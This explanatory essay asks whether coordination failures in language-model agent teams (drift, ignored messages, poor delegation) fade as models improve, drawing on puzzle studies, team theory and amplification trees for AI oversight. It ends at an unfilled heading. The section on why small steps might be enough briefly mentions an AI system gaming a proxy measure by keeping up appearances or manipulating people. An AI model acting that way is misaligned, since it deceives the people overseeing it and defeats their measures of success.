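# Do coordination failures in language-model agent teams shrink as the models improve?

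## Agent teams, amplification trees and three ways they go wrong

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when it can use tools, for example to open files or run a test, and choose each next step based on the results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide for software developers, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs this process itself, and "workflow" for those in which a programmer has fixed the steps beforehand. An agent team is several language-model agents that exchange messages or share files to complete one task. A single agent is one model instance that does the whole task in one continuous context. The context is all the text available to the model as it works.

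Developers build agent teams because a context has a limited size and several agents can work at the same time. But teams also fail in ways that a single agent does not. They drift off the task, one agent disregards what another has told it, or a piece of work goes to an agent that lacks what it needs. Whether such failures will fade as the underlying models improve matters to anyone who uses these teams. It also matters to AI safety research that proposes supervising powerful AI through amplification trees, which are large hierarchies of question-answerers, because those hierarchies divide work too.

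### A team at work

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants customers to be able to pay with gift cards, and adds that the cards can pay for goods but not shipping. The agent team in this example works as described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature of Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

The request goes to the orchestrator, the agent that splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results (Anthropic calls it the team lead). The orchestrator reads the shop's code and chooses a decomposition, a division of the task into parts that agents can work on separately. A server agent will write the code that looks up a card and deducts a payment. A page agent will build the part of the checkout page where the customer enters a card number and sees the amount still due. A shared task list holds both jobs and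 a third, testing a complete purchase, which no agent can claim until the first two are done.

Each agent then starts with its own context. It loads the project's standing instructions and the prompt the orchestrator wrote for it, and it can open the project's files. The orchestrator's earlier conversation does not carry over, so the page agent sees the owner's remark about shipping only if the orchestrator copies it into the prompt.

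The agents send each other messages while they work. The server agent stores balances in cents, so it tells the page agent that a $25 card will arrive as the number 2500. The software puts this message in the page agent's mailbox, a file on disk, from which it enters the page agent's context. The page agent then adds a line of code that divides the number by 100 before displaying it.

The last step is merging the work. Two agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes, so Anthropic advises users to give each agent different files. Course slides from UT Austin describe a stricter form of isolation that Anthropic used in an experiment on building a compiler. Every agent works on a private copy of the code and claims a task by committing a small file with its name in it. In the shop, the orchestrator collects the two pieces, has the purchase test run, and reports to the owner.

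The scaffold is everything around the models in this story: the prompts, tools, mailboxes, task list and rules about who may do what. The orchestrator and the two workers may well be copies of one model, in which case only the scaffold gives them different roles. The scaffold also determines some outcomes that an observer could wrongly attribute to the model's judgment. In Claude Code, for example, a teammate that has written a plan in read-only mode sends it to the lead for approval, and the software approves it on arrival, without the lead reviewing it.

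Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compare such a team to a network of computers that share a job. In both, each member sees only part of the whole, exchanges messages with the others instead of sharing one memory, and can fail. Members also work at the same time, so one may act on something another has just changed. But computers in a network follow formal protocols, whereas agents write to each other in ordinary language, which the recipient may misunderstand. Mieczkowski and colleagues also distinguish centralized teams, where one coordinator assigns the work, from decentralized ones, where the agents divide it among themselves. The gift-card team is centralized.

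### The same task, gone wrong

A coordination failure arises between agents, on a task whose parts they could do alone. If the server agent checks that the balance is greater than the price, when it should check for "greater than or equal to", a customer with a $25 card cannot buy a $25 mug. That is not a coordination failure, because one agent building the entire feature could have made the same mistake.

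Derailment is a team drifting away from its task. Suppose the server agent finds that the shop's discount codes work much like gift cards and proposes to the page agent that they handle both with one piece of code. The page agent agrees and suggests a redesigned checkout to match, and the server agent adapts its plan to the redesign. Sixty messages later the shop has a new discount system but still no way to redeem a gift card, although every message was a sensible reply to the one before. A single agent can drift too, and when a team member goes off on a tangent without prompting from the others, the failure is an individual one that happens to occur in a team. In this example, the agents led each other away from what the owner had asked for, one reply at a time.

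Ignored input occurs when an agent receives relevant information or a correction from a teammate and does not use it. For example, the page agent acknowledges the server agent's message about cents but leaves the display code unchanged, so a customer with a $25 card reads that it holds $2,500. If the server agent had never sent the message, this would not be ignored input. A lone agent can make a similar mistake by choosing cents in one file and writing another as if it had chosen dollars, but that is an ordinary error because no information had to pass between agents.

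Mis-delegation means splitting a task badly, or giving a part to an agent without the information or the role to do it. The orchestrator asks the page agent to calculate the amount due but leaves out the owner's rule about shipping. The page agent follows its prompt exactly, and the shop starts letting customers pay for shipping with gift cards. Neither worker could have caught the mistake from its own context. A single agent would have had the owner's sentence in its context, though it might still have overlooked it. Vague prompts cause a milder form of the same problem. Another set of slides from UT Austin contrasts a bare instruction to research a topic thoroughly with one that specifies the question, the sources, the form of the answer and when to stop. The slides cite Anthropic's report that vague requests led to duplicated searches and gaps.

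The broken shop alone doesn't show which failure occurred. When the customer sees $2,500, the page agent may have had the message and ignored it (ignored input). The orchestrator may have assigned the display to an agent that had no way to learn the unit (mis-delegation). Or the page agent may have written the division by 100 but applied it to the wrong variable (an ordinary error). Telling these apart requires reading the agents' messages, and even then two readers may disagree about whether to blame the orchestrator for a terse prompt or the page agent for not asking.

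Teams also fail in other ways, and researchers at Berkeley have compiled a longer taxonomy. Anthropic warns users that the lead agent sometimes starts doing the work itself instead of waiting for its teammates, or treats the team as finished while tasks remain open. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which blocks every task that depends on it.

### A tree of questions

An amplification tree is a hierarchy in which an answerer sends sub-questions to further answerers and combines their replies. The idea began with a thought experiment by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the machine to hand. The person can put sub-questions to what are, in effect, copies of themselves, who can put smaller questions to further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this idealized tree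 HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In practice, the answerers might be models trained for the role or merely prompted to play it.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, illustrate the method with a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Here is a small version with made-up figures, in which design A is a tram line and design B a set of bus lanes:

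- Which design should the city build?
  - Which serves riders better?
    - How many people live near a stop? *A: 60,000. B: 90,000.*
    - How long does a typical trip take? *A: 22 minutes. B: 31 minutes.*
  - Which costs less over thirty years?
    - What does construction cost? *A: $400 million. B: $120 million.*
    - What does upkeep cost per year? *A: $6 million. B: $11 million.*
  - What could go wrong with each? *A: the tram may open years late. B: cars may block the lanes.*

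Questions go down the tree and answers come back up. The person answering the cost question never looks at a map. They add thirty years of upkeep to the price of construction, get $580 million for the tram and $450 million for the buses, and reply "B, by about $130 million". The person answering the question about riders reports that the buses reach 50% more people and that the tram saves nine minutes a trip. The person at the top gets three short replies and must decide whether saving nine minutes a trip is worth $130 million, a risk of delay and leaving thirty thousand people out of reach. That decision is partly a value judgment, and Christiano and colleagues hope that a model trained on such decisions will learn the values along with the facts.

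### Amplification and distillation

Nobody can run HCH, because its tree is infinite, and even a finite tree would need many people for every question. Iterated amplification approximates it through training. A human expert H works with copies of a model X. Given a question Q, H asks a useful sub-question and X answers it. After a fixed number of these rounds, H writes an answer A. This is called amplification, because H and the copies of X together can do more than X alone. In the next step, distillation, X trains on the pairs of Q and A until it can give directly the answers that took H and the copies many steps. The improved X then becomes H's assistant. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra (2018) summarizes the loop in one line of pseudocode, which in the present notation repeatedly replaces X with Distill(Amplify(H, X)).

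At first X answers at random, so H gets no help from it and X learns only the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. If H always asks X two sub-questions and X copies the results perfectly, the number of human judgments behind an answer grows by the rule N(t+1) = 1 + 2N(t), starting from zero. That gives one judgment after the first round, three after the second, 1,023 after the tenth and more than a million after the twentieth. To reduce the expert's workload, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines the replies, and use that model to produce the training data.

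The finished X may reach its answers by a quite different method from the tree's. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because working through a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go. That program used its neural network many times to search through possible moves, found better moves than the network would have picked alone, and then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. Go has a winner, so the program always had an outside measure of success. Iterated amplification is meant for questions without such a measure, where the only standard is how H splits a question and combines the replies.

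### Why small steps might be enough

Amplification trees were designed for tasks that nobody can check. A person cannot tell by reading a transit plan whether it is the best one, and seeing how the transit system turns out takes ten years for each data point. The usual fallback is to train on a stand-in that is easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a capable AI system may learn to raise that measure by keeping up appearances or manipulating people. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that people can break a piece of the task into clear smaller components, and that they can do the smallest pieces themselves, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If both assumptions hold, an amplification tree avoids the need for a stand-in, and many modest judgments could add up to an answer that no person could have produced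 or checked whole.

Christiano and colleagues' scheme requires little from collaboration. If ten copies of X do 10 percent better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so the scheme can handle tasks that are hard to do in parallel. And because the copies are trained only to answer the question in front of them, H doesn't have to manage competing goals or politics among them.

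The whole loop has to meet more demanding conditions. Cotra lists three that seem necessary, though probably not sufficient. The first two are that neither distillation nor amplification introduces aims that the overseer lacks. The third is that at least some people, given enough memory and time, can keep improving their answers without limit by delegating to assistants about as intelligent as themselves. This third condition is a strong claim about decomposition, and nothing in the construction guarantees it.

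### The worry about bureaucracy

In the tram example, suppose the person who timed the trips assumed a new bridge over the river, while the person who priced construction assumed the tram would take the longer route over the old one. Each answer is right for the route that person had in mind, but together they pair the faster route's travel time with the slower route's construction cost. The person at the top sees only the short replies, which show no sign of the mismatch. Critics of HCH expect a large tree to be full of such cases. They call it an infinite bureaucracy, in which every member does its part but the overall purpose gets lost between the levels.

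A proponent can answer by adding a question about how the parts fit together. OpenAI gives the example of defending a computer network, which a person might split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks could interact. Similarly, asking "Do all the branches assume the same route?" would have exposed the missing bridge. But somebody has to think of asking it, and the people best placed to notice the mismatch are at the bottom of separate branches.

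This stems from a disagreement about why human bureaucracies fail. If they fail mainly because people pursue their own interests, a hierarchy of identical answerers with no interests of their own should avoid most of the damage. The critics reply that most office workers mean well and their organizations still fail, because problems are hard to divide cleanly and a manager without the relevant background cannot tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one.

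Agent teams are relevant to that dispute because they too can consist of identical workers with no careers to advance, and people can already observe them. Each of the gift-card failures has a counterpart in a tree. An answerer may replace its question with a more interesting one, combine the replies without using the one that mattered, or send down a question that omits a fact the recipient needs. Two open questions are whether coordination failures in agent teams fade as the models get stronger or persist because the work passes through several agents, and whether the answer also applies to amplification trees, whose members would be trained differently and follow different rules about what they may pass to one another.

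## The case that better models coordinate better

One view is that coordination consists of skills a model also uses when it works alone: following instructions, keeping track of what others know, asking for missing information and checking results. On this view, agent teams fail because their members are still mediocre at these skills, and the failures should shrink as the models improve.

The broken gift-card shop fits this account well. The page agent that left $2,500 on the screen did not act on a message it had read. The orchestrator that omitted the shipping rule lost track of what the page agent could see. The page agent could have asked whether a gift card covers the whole bill, and a test purchase with a shipping charge would have exposed both mistakes. A single agent on a long job needs the same abilities. It has to act on a remark the user made hours earlier, remember which files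 it has read, ask about an ambiguous request and test its own code.

Small improvements in these abilities could also matter a lot to a team. Suppose, for illustration, that a job takes forty handovers between agents, each goes right with probability p, and a single bad one ruins the result. If handovers fail independently, the team succeeds with probability p^40, which is 13% for p = 0.95 and 67% for p = 0.99. Real errors can often be repaired, so a model that is also better at checking gains more than this. But people give better models longer jobs, and with two hundred handovers, a team with p = 0.99 succeeds only 13% of the time.

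### Thirty-two puzzles, each split in two

The most direct evidence for this view comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues in *The Collaboration Tax* (August 2026). They took 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can solve and gave two copies of the same model half of the information each. Some puzzles are spatial, such as mazes and maps of one-way streets. Others are relational, such as tracing ancestors through a family tree. The rest are constraint puzzles, such as seating plans and meeting schedules. In the scheduling puzzle, each agent knows when half of the participants are free, so neither can schedule a meeting between people from both halves without hearing from the other.

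For comparison, one agent received the whole puzzle and could revise its answer once. The paired copies exchanged messages until one announced an answer or they reached fifty exchanges. A small language model then extracted the final answer from the conversation, and a program scored it from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Sun and colleagues tested eleven models from seven providers and ran every combination of model, puzzle and condition 50 times, which produced 17,600 paired conversations.

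The coordination gap is a model's score working alone with all the information minus the score of a team of its copies on the same work. Sun and colleagues call it the collaboration tax, and for a model M and a puzzle T they calculate it as

tax(M, T) = solo score(M, T) − pair score(M, T).

They also prove that the gap cannot be negative if the solo agent is ideal, because an ideal agent holding both halves could work out anything a pair with one half each could. So in theory, better models can at best bring the gap on these puzzles down to zero.

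On average, the pairs lost 28% of the solo score. They lost 44% on spatial puzzles, 24% on relational ones and 15% on constraint puzzles, and this order held for every model. More capable models lost less. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success. At the top of the range, GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, a loss of about 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.945 to 0.869, a loss of 8%. Pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.802, so they lost at most 20% even if a single copy would have scored perfectly. Pairs of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, scored 0.352. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat a single copy, which is possible because real solo agents are not ideal.

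Sun and colleagues tested whether the losses came from the difficulty of combining two partial views by giving a single agent both halves in the same partial form that a pair would see. The agent kept 93% of its complete-puzzle score on spatial puzzles and 97% on the others, so on most puzzles more than four-fifths of the gap appeared only when the halves went to two agents. The limit of fifty exchanges also explains little of the loss. About 4% of conversations reached it, and leaving them out changes the average loss by less than one percentage point.

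Sun and colleagues say the loss declines monotonically with capability, meaning that each more capable model loses less than the one below it. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because their chart ranks the eleven models by average gap, which may not be their order of capability. The gaps of the weakest models are also hard to interpret. The puzzles are supposed to be easy for one agent, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.575 alone, and when a model struggles alone, its gap mixes coordination failures with ordinary errors. The steepness of the trend also depends on whether one compares absolute losses, relative losses or odds. Still, none of this seems enough to explain the difference between losing 6% and losing half.

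### Where the conversations break

To find out why pairs fail, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations, grouped the descriptions into sixteen themes and sorted the themes into four stages: grounding, querying, integration and re-derivation. A separate model then judged whether the agents in each paired conversation had completed each stage. Four human experts also labeled 100 of the conversations. The model's judgments matched the experts' majority fairly well on the first three stages and less well on re-derivation.

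A conversation is grounded if every claim can be traced to something one of the agents can see. In a street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when listing its walls, so a wall at (3,1) became one at (1,3). Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two agreed on a route around obstacles that did not exist. Querying means at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact. In a logic puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues but never asked for the ones they lacked, and they got one cell in twelve right.

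Integration means writing out what the two agents' views show together before making the decisive proposal. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro skipped this in a maze, agreed on a single step to the right and declared the puzzle finished after four messages. Re-derivation means that the agent receiving an answer works it out again before accepting it. In another maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall at (3,4), proposed a route through (3,4) and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to notice the contradiction.

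Nearly all successful conversations were grounded. Of the failed ones, 67% lacked at least two of the four stages and 22% lacked all of them. Another 13% had all four, so missing stages do not explain every failure.

These stages involve reporting accurately, asking, keeping track of what the other agent knows, and checking, which are close to the abilities the optimistic view starts from. But three of the four examples come from high-scoring models. Strong models skip the same steps as weak ones, though apparently less often.

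### A cheap fix

If pairs fail because they skip these steps, then telling them not to should help. Sun and colleagues added four rules to the prompt:

- Give the source of every figure you state, and keep assumptions out of the final answer.
- Ask your partner one specific question in your second message.
- Write out the combined facts from both views before proposing an answer.
- Do not end the conversation until your partner has redone the work. "I agree" is not enough.

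Together the rules recovered 38% of the gap, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 52%. The agents also took fewer turns on average, 15.9 instead of 18.2, though they wrote longer messages.

Sun and colleagues also removed the rules one at a time. The recovery dropped from 38% to 10% without the rule about redoing the work, to 18% without the mandatory question, and to 28% without the sources. Removing the rule about combining the views barely changed the recovery (36%), although a missing integration step had been the best single predictor of the gap in the original conversations. The intervals are wide, so the ranking of the rules could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

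A few lines of instructions recovered more than a third of the loss, which would not have happened if dividing the work put a hard limit on how well two agents could do. That favors the optimists over anyone who thinks the gap is built into teamwork. But the models evidently had the abilities they needed, since they used them when told to. The pairs lacked the habit of asking and checking, and a more capable model might lack it too. (A game in which agents lose nothing by sharing information tests that possibility more directly.) Developers could supply the habit through a better scaffold or through training for teamwork, without making the model smarter.

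An optimist can reply that knowing when to ask, without being told, is part of being capable, and that GPT-5 had a small gap without any special prompt. A statistical analysis by Sun and colleagues, which tried to predict the gap from features of the conversation such as its length and how often the agents disagreed, offers some support. The predictions were fairly accurate for puzzles left out of the analysis, but not for the size of a new model's gap, so something about the model mattered beyond those features.

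Testing the same prompt separately on weak and strong models would help to settle this. If strong models already ask and check without being told to, the prompt should help them little. Sun and colleagues do not name the models they used in this experiment. The models were probably among the weaker ones, because without the extra rules those pairs averaged 0.40, below the eleven-model average in each of the three groups of puzzles.

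More than 60% of the gap remained after the prompt. Sun and colleagues suspect that the limit of fifty exchanges explains part of what remained, but it can't explain much if so few conversations reached the limit.

### The split maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) introduced the method of splitting one puzzle between two copies of a model in *The Collaboration Gap*, first released in November 2025. Their mazes measured six by six cells, with walls in about 30% of the cells and a solution of seven to nine steps. Each agent sees a map with about half of the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents may take one step at a time, and only when both agree. Nobody tells them how to describe a location or who should lead.

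Davidson and colleagues scored each attempt as (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short of the goal on an eight-step route scores 0.75. They tested 32 models, pairing each with a copy of itself for 100 attempts. Half of the models solved the mazes almost perfectly when working alone with the full map, but nearly all did worse in pairs. The table gives each pair's average score and, in parentheses, the share of mazes it completed.

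| Family | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5: 0.99 (97%) | GPT-5-mini: 0.86 (67%) | GPT-5-nano: 0.38 (5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 | Pro: 0.84 (74%) | Flash: 0.76 (64%) | Flash-Lite: 0.36 (4%) |
| Claude | Opus 4.1: 0.85 (72%) | Sonnet 4: 0.48 (23%) | Haiku 3.5: 0.41 (1%) |

GPT-5 did better than the table shows, because its few recorded failures came from the grading software misreading its route. It also lost very little on 8×8 and 10×10 mazes, where the other strong models did considerably worse. The collapse was especially severe in small models trained to imitate a larger one. Davidson and colleagues call this distillation too, although here the model imitates a single larger model, not an amplification tree.

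Larger models did not always score higher. Pairs of Grok 3 scored 0.41, while pairs of the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini spoke first. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes got stuck confirming a move they had already agreed on. At other times the two agents explored separately. The rules did not clearly forbid this, but the grading software could not track it, so the test itself accounts for part of their low score.

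The opening messages help explain the differences. OpenAI's o3, whose pairs scored 0.88, began one conversation by typing out its entire map, stating that it counted rows and columns from zero at the top left, and asking about particular hidden cells. GPT-4.1-mini can also solve these mazes alone, but its pairs scored 0.39. It opened by explaining the symbols and asking what its partner could see near the start. It didn't propose a way of naming locations, so the two copies had to invent one as they went or work without one.

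To test how much the opening matters, Davidson and colleagues used a method they call relay inference, in which o3 starts a conversation with a weaker model and is then replaced by a second copy of that model. A single message from o3 substantially raised the scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At that point o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so it could not have passed on a full solution, but it did supply a common way of describing the maze. Bringing o3 in after two copies of the weaker model had talked for several turns helped less, perhaps because o3 tends to imitate the style of the conversation it joins.

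The relay supports the optimistic view because a more capable model opened the conversation better without being told how. But as in the prompt experiment, the weaker models could work within a good arrangement and failed only at setting one up.

It is also unclear whether a strong opener generally helps. When Sun and colleagues paired GPT-5 with GPT-4.1-nano, the pair scored 0.71 if GPT-5 spoke first and 0.76 if GPT-4.1-nano did. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5, the order made no difference. All of these mixed pairs scored closer to what the stronger model usually scored with a copy of itself than to what the weaker model did. None scored as high as the stronger model and its copy, though, so a weak member can still hold back a capable one.

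### Large teams in use

Teams much larger than two have also done substantial work. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that in the compiler experiment, sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks with little supervision, for about $20,000. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

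Such cases make it hard to argue that agent teams inevitably fail as they grow. But they are much weaker evidence than the puzzles. Anthropic's search had no single-agent comparison, so nobody can calculate its coordination gap. A search through databases may also need little coordination, since agents can examine different sequences without knowing what the others found.

Credit for the finding is also disputed. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts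 and that its biology team could not access them, according to The Irish Times (2026) in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. If Mestre is right about the guidance, people did some of the coordination.

### Two agents, older models and small puzzles

Both puzzle studies use only two agents, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to larger teams. Two agents have one line of communication between them, while ten have 45 if everyone talks to everyone, and they also have to settle who speaks when. Making one agent an orchestrator can reduce the 45 lines to nine, but it then has to understand the other nine agents and remember what each of them knows. On the optimistic view, a sufficiently capable orchestrator will manage this, but experiments with pairs can't test that prediction.

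The age of the models seems at first to be a smaller problem for the optimists. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. If the trend continues, the newer models should lose less than 6% on the same puzzles.

However, newer models do not necessarily work better together. In October 2026, Shi, Hussing and colleagues used the split maze again in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, testing models that included the more recent GPT-5.4-nano. It solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the full map, but two copies exchanging unrestricted messages solved almost none. The scores are not directly comparable with those of Davidson and colleagues, because this test was stricter: the agents had a fixed number of messages and had to get every move right. Even so, both studies, a year apart, found that a model can be good at the task alone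 and nearly useless at it in a pair.

Shi and colleagues got better results by letting each agent send only its estimate of how likely each of the four possible moves was to be correct. These estimates were often misleading, so they trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct them. Correcting the estimates at least doubled the success rate of each of the four models they tested. For GPT-5.4-nano, though, a crude rule that replaced any preference for going up or left with an even chance of down or right worked about as well. Much of the improvement therefore came from knowing that the goal was at the bottom right, and little from better teamwork.

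An optimist can fairly reply that GPT-5.4-nano is a small model and that small models also did badly in the earlier studies. But this reply narrows the claim that better models coordinate better. Improvement from one generation to the next does not close the gap by itself, and a model's solo skill on a task is a poor predictor of how well a pair will do.

A harder problem is that the puzzle results may not carry over to real work. Sun and colleagues argue that their four stages apply to software as well, where an agent might make an ungrounded claim about a function that does not exist, or guess what a teammate's function returns instead of asking. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gap is wider in real work than in mazes. Real teams have some help that the puzzle pairs lacked, such as automated tests that reject a wrong answer. But the puzzles are unusually easy to share. A map of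 a six-by-six maze has only 36 characters, so an agent can copy its whole half into one message, as o3 did, and its partner then has all the information a single agent would have. This may be why the best models lose so little. An agent that has read through a large codebase cannot fit everything it knows into one message and has to choose what to leave out.

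## The case that failures come from dividing the work

An orchestrator usually has more information than it can pass on, so each worker starts with incomplete information. On the opposing view, most team failures start with this gap, and better models will remove only some of them because dividing the work itself loses information. A stronger model may write better instructions, but it still has to write them before it is clear which details will matter. In the gift-card shop, leaving the shipping rule out of the page agent's prompt could have looked reasonable at the time, because that agent's job was to display an amount. The rule became relevant only when the agent had to work out what the amount included.

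### Marschak's theory of teams

Economists have a theory of how an organization can fall short even when everyone in it wants the same thing. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Jacob Marschak (1955) started his scientific study of organizations with a simple kind, the team. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), by Marschak and Roy Radner, defines a team as an organization whose members have only common interests. Nobody in such a team shirks or competes for promotion, but the members differ in what they know and what they can do.

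HCH is a team in this sense because its answerers have no interests of their own. Such a team can still do worse than one well-informed person.

Suppose two shop managers share one delivery van. Each shop is equally likely to have a busy or a quiet day, independently of the other, and each manager can see only their own shop. A delivery to a busy shop earns $100 and one to a quiet shop earns nothing. If both managers call the van, neither gets it. Someone who could see both shops would send the van to a busy one whenever there was one, which is three days out of four, and average $75 a day. If each manager calls the van when their own shop is busy, they earn $100 on days when exactly one shop is busy and nothing on other days, so they average $50. No other pair of rules does better, so cleverer managers would still average $50.

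In general, each team member i observes y_i and chooses an action a_i = α_i(y_i), where α_i is that member's decision rule. The team's payoff u(a_1, …, a_n, x) depends on all the actions and on the state of the world x, and the team looks for the rules with the highest expected payoff. Like the ideal solo agent in Sun and colleagues' proof, a single agent that observes every y_i can always do at least as well as the team, because it could copy the team's rules.

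Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, prove a version of this for networks of agents whose messages flow toward one final answerer. A central agent that has all the agents' original outputs could carry out the intermediate steps itself and produce the same messages the final answerer receives, so it never has to do worse than the network.

### What the argument leaves open

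The proof shows which of the two is ahead but not by how much, and the gap can be zero. If the first manager tells the second each morning whether her shop is busy, and he calls the van only when his shop is busy and hers is not, they earn the full $75. If he mishears her one morning in ten, they earn $70. So the loss depends on whether a message can carry what the recipient needs, as it easily could in the split mazes.

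The argument also compares the team with an ideal agent, but a real agent makes mistakes that a second agent may catch. This may be how some pairs beat a single copy of the model on the constraint puzzles.

People also use teams to save time, which the argument ignores. Here the structure of the task sets a limit of its own, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s workers can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most

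S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If half the work can be done in parallel (p = 0.5), even an unlimited number of agents can only halve the time. If 90% can (p = 0.9), five agents can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this with teams of up to five agents on sets of twenty small programming jobs. When each agent had its jobs assigned in advance, the median speedup was 1.36. When the agents divided the jobs among themselves, the median was 0.88, meaning the teams were typically slower than one agent working alone. The self-organizing teams overwrote each other's files and started writing functions before the code they depended on existed. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned jobs.

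A better model can't raise Amdahl's limit unless it finds a new way to split the job. But how close a team came to the limit depended on the model. On the most parallel jobs with assigned work, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell significantly short of it, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not.

The most important gap in the argument is that there may be no agent that can see everything. A central agent with room for a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) can hold at most 200 reports of 5,000 tokens each. When a job overflows a single agent's context, the agent has to summarize its earlier work and continue from the summary. Like a team member, it then depends on notes written without knowing what would matter later. For jobs of that size, the useful comparison is between what a single agent loses in its summaries and what a team loses in the notes its members pass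 to each other.

### When a hierarchy amplifies and when it collapses

When there are too many reports for one reader, the team has to combine them in stages. Liu and colleagues study when this helps, using a tree of agents that answers a yes-or-no question. Each agent at the bottom votes, and each agent higher up takes the majority vote of the b agents directly below it and passes the result on. They measure accuracy by the bias μ = 2p − 1, where p is now the probability of a correct answer, so μ is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for an agent that is always right.

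Three quantities determine whether a small bias grows or shrinks on its way up:

- Message fidelity, γ, is the fraction of the bias that survives a message. If recipients misread a fraction ε of the votes, γ = 1 − 2ε.
- Shared errors, ρ, is the correlation between the agents' mistakes. In the model, the b agents all cast one identical vote with probability ρ and otherwise vote independently.
- Fan-in, b, is the number of agents that report to each parent.

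Each layer multiplies a small bias by approximately

α = γ [ρ + (1 − ρ) g(b)],

where g(b) is the gain from a majority vote among b independent voters. It is 1.5 for three voters, 1.875 for five and about 2.19 for seven, growing roughly with the square root of b. If α is 1 or less, accuracy falls toward that of a coin flip as the tree gets deeper. If α is greater than 1, any advantage over chance grows until it settles at a fixed level, which is short of perfect if recipients misread any votes.

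Small changes can move a tree from one regime to the other. With five reports per parent and one vote in five misread, a tree improves on its members when ρ is 0.1 (α is about 1.07), but when ρ is 0.3 (α is about 0.97), a deep enough tree does no better than guessing.

The formula does not include the accuracy of the agents at the bottom. In a collapsing tree, better agents only increase the number of layers it takes for the answer to become worthless. Even a tree that amplifies can be less accurate than one good agent. With five reports per parent, one vote in twenty misread and ρ = 0.3, α is about 1.45, but a deep tree settles at just under 98% accuracy regardless of its members' skill, so an agent that is right 99% of the time would do better alone.

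A stronger model could still change some of these quantities. It could write clearer messages and misread fewer of them, which would raise γ. A larger context would let a parent read more reports, or longer ones, since b reports of m tokens must fit into W. Shared errors are harder to fix this way, because copies of a better model make fewer mistakes but may well make the remaining ones together. Using different models or independent checks would lower ρ more directly.

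*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how similar behavior can harm a group. Nine agents each chose between two services or waited, and the group could complete all eight available jobs only if enough agents went to each service. With two of the models, researchers compared groups whose members all received the same number with groups whose members received different numbers. The overall rate of choosing each service hardly changed, but the group results differed markedly. Giving the agents different numbers reduced the waste without any improvement in the model.

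A hierarchy also has to outperform a single agent with the same computing budget. Liu and colleagues assume that a single agent's bias grows in proportion to its budget raised to a power β, and that a tree's bias grows with the number of bottom agents raised to the power s = log α / log b. While the biases are small, the tree can overtake the single agent only if s is greater than β. In the example with α = 1.45, s is about 0.23, so doubling the number of bottom agents raises the tree's bias by about 17%. If doubling a single agent's budget raises its bias by more than that, the single agent is the better use of the extra computing. Under these assumptions s can never exceed one half, so the tree cannot meet the condition if the single agent uses extra computing well enough that β is at least one half.

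In this model, all the agents in the tree vote on the same question. In the gift-card team, the server agent and the page agent did different jobs, so voting could not have corrected the missing shipping rule. The tram example also divided the work, with one branch estimating costs and another estimating travel times. Liu and colleagues checked the threshold only in simulations that follow the model's assumptions, and they present the model as a way to diagnose teams rather than a faithful simulation of them. The model gives a precise reason why better agents might not make a better hierarchy. To find out whether that reason applies to a real team, someone would have to measure how often its agents misread each other and how often they are wrong together.

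### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

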